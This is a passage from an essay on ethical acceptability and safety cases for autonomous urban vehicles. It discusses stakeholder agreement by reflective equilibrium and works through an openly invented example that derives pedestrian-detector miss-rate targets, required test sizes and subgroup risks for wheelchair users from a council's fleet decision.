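McDermid and colleagues address this with *reflective equilibrium*, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The participants compare their judgements about the particular case with general ethical principles and with technical and financial facts. When these conflict, they revise whichever seems least secure, and they continue until nobody wants further changes. For instance, a lone traveller who first demands a private vehicle might hear that private vehicles would leave wheelchair users behind, and then accept a shared one that lets her see who is on board.

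Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful participants could keep rejecting any result that does not favour them. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on a conclusion that everyone affected could accept.

This is a sensible way to hold the discussion, but reflective equilibrium is the state people are in once they agree, and they may never get there. The definition of ethical acceptability allows a system to go ahead over an *unreasonable* objection, so somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable. In a city, that will probably be the elected council. The council can legitimately decide by a vote, as long as it doesn't call the result a consensus. McDermid and colleagues suggest recording each stakeholder's position, and the record would be most useful after such a vote,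 because the people who lost could later show that they had predicted the harm.

There is only a little evidence that any of this works in practice. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their city example does not show the process of reaching an equilibrium. Kaas, Porter and Lim (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, report interim findings from applying the ethics argument to Dora, an AI system that talks to patients by telephone. The work identified some of Dora's benefits and produced some unexpected findings. The unexpected findings are encouraging, because Porter and colleagues say one sign of success would be that the method reveals issues that other methods miss. They also want it to lead to changes that make a system fairer and, in the longer term, to systems that people welcome more, which an interim study of one product can't establish.

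The older method for comparing designs has had somewhat more use. *Managing the Evolution of Dependability Cases for Systems of Systems* (Despotou, 2007) evaluated a fuller version of it through peer review, pilot studies and industrial examples. These can show that engineers can follow the method, but showing that it improves their decisions would require a comparison with similar projects that did not use it.

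### From the agreement to the detector

Suppose the city agrees on 140 shuttles and 100 two-seaters. Pedestrians bear much of the risk but are not among the passenger groups in the tables, so they accept the plan only if the new fleet injures no more pedestrians a year than the buses do. This is the acceptance criterion. The calculation below uses the published distances, but the injury figures and encounter rates are invented.

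If the buses injure eight pedestrians a year, the new fleet may injure at most eight. The new fleet drives about 27 million km a year, so the system requirement is at most 0.30 injuries per million km. The buses carry 20 passengers each on average, so they drive only about 4.6 million km a year and injure 1.75 pedestrians per million km. The new vehicles therefore must be almost six times safer per kilometre to do no more harm in total.

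The engineers then allocate a quarter of the limit, or two injuries a year, to missed detections. If a vehicle has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 km, the fleet has about 268,000 such encounters a year. The detector fails when it misses the pedestrian for too long. If one in ten of these failures ends in an injury, the detector can fail at most 20 times a year, or once in about 13,400 encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, the team must test about 40,000 independent encounters without a failure.

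The same calculation for the other fleets shows how much the choice of fleet affects the component.

| Fleet | Daily driving | Permitted dangerous misses | Encounters to test without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 shuttles (Fleet C) | 50,000 km | 1 in 9,100 | 27,000 |
| 140 shuttles and 100 two-seaters | 73,000 km | 1 in 13,400 | 40,000 |
| 500 small vehicles (Fleet A) | 146,000 km | 1 in 26,600 | 80,000 |

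Adding two-seaters for lone travellers cuts the permitted miss rate by about a third. The people developing the detector might never learn why their target had changed unless the safety case traced the change back to the agreement. In the BIG Argument, the condition about pedestrians would come from the ethics argument, the limit per kilometre would belong in SACE's safe operating concept, and the figure of 1 in 13,400 would be the allocated requirement that AMLAS starts from.

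### When test results should reopen the agreement

Most disappointing test results are for the engineers to address. If the team has tested 30,000 encounters without a failure, it can claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, which is enough for Fleet C but not for the agreed fleet. More testing or a better detector may close the gap.

If neither does, the agreement should be reopened. The city could then lower the vehicles' speed, which lengthens everyone's journey; buy fewer two-seaters, which takes away what lone travellers had gained; or permit more injuries to pedestrians. Each option breaks a promise to somebody, so the engineers shouldn't choose among them alone.

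A detector can also pass its overall test and still undermine the agreement. Suppose it dangerously misses wheelchair users in 1 encounter in 1,000 and everyone else in 1 in 16,000. If wheelchair users account for 1% of encounters, the overall rate is about 1 in 13,900, which meets the requirement. But wheelchair users face 16 times the risk of other pedestrians, and blue-badge holders, who had already accepted a loss of autonomy, agreed to a different distribution of risk from the one the city would give them.

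The planned test would probably not reveal this. Only about 400 of its 40,000 encounters would involve a wheelchair user, and at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 67% chance of no misses among them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users. The agreement should therefore list the groups that need separate tests, because the detector's developers may have no other reason to test those groups separately.

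False detections can undermine the benefits. If needless braking slowed the shuttles by 10%, the city would need about 11% more of them to carry the same passengers, which would raise costs and manufacturing emissions. Passengers who agreed to share shuttles in return for punctual service might also change their minds.

McDermid and colleagues call for monitoring throughout a system's life, because the evidence and the way people use the service will change. Porter and colleagues suggest, in their robotaxi example, that residents might agree to the service only if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service when quality falls below an agreed threshold. A city could set similar thresholds for the detector, such as a maximum ratio between the miss rates for any two groups. It should set them before testing starts, because a council that has already paid for 240 vehicles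 will be tempted to find any result acceptable.
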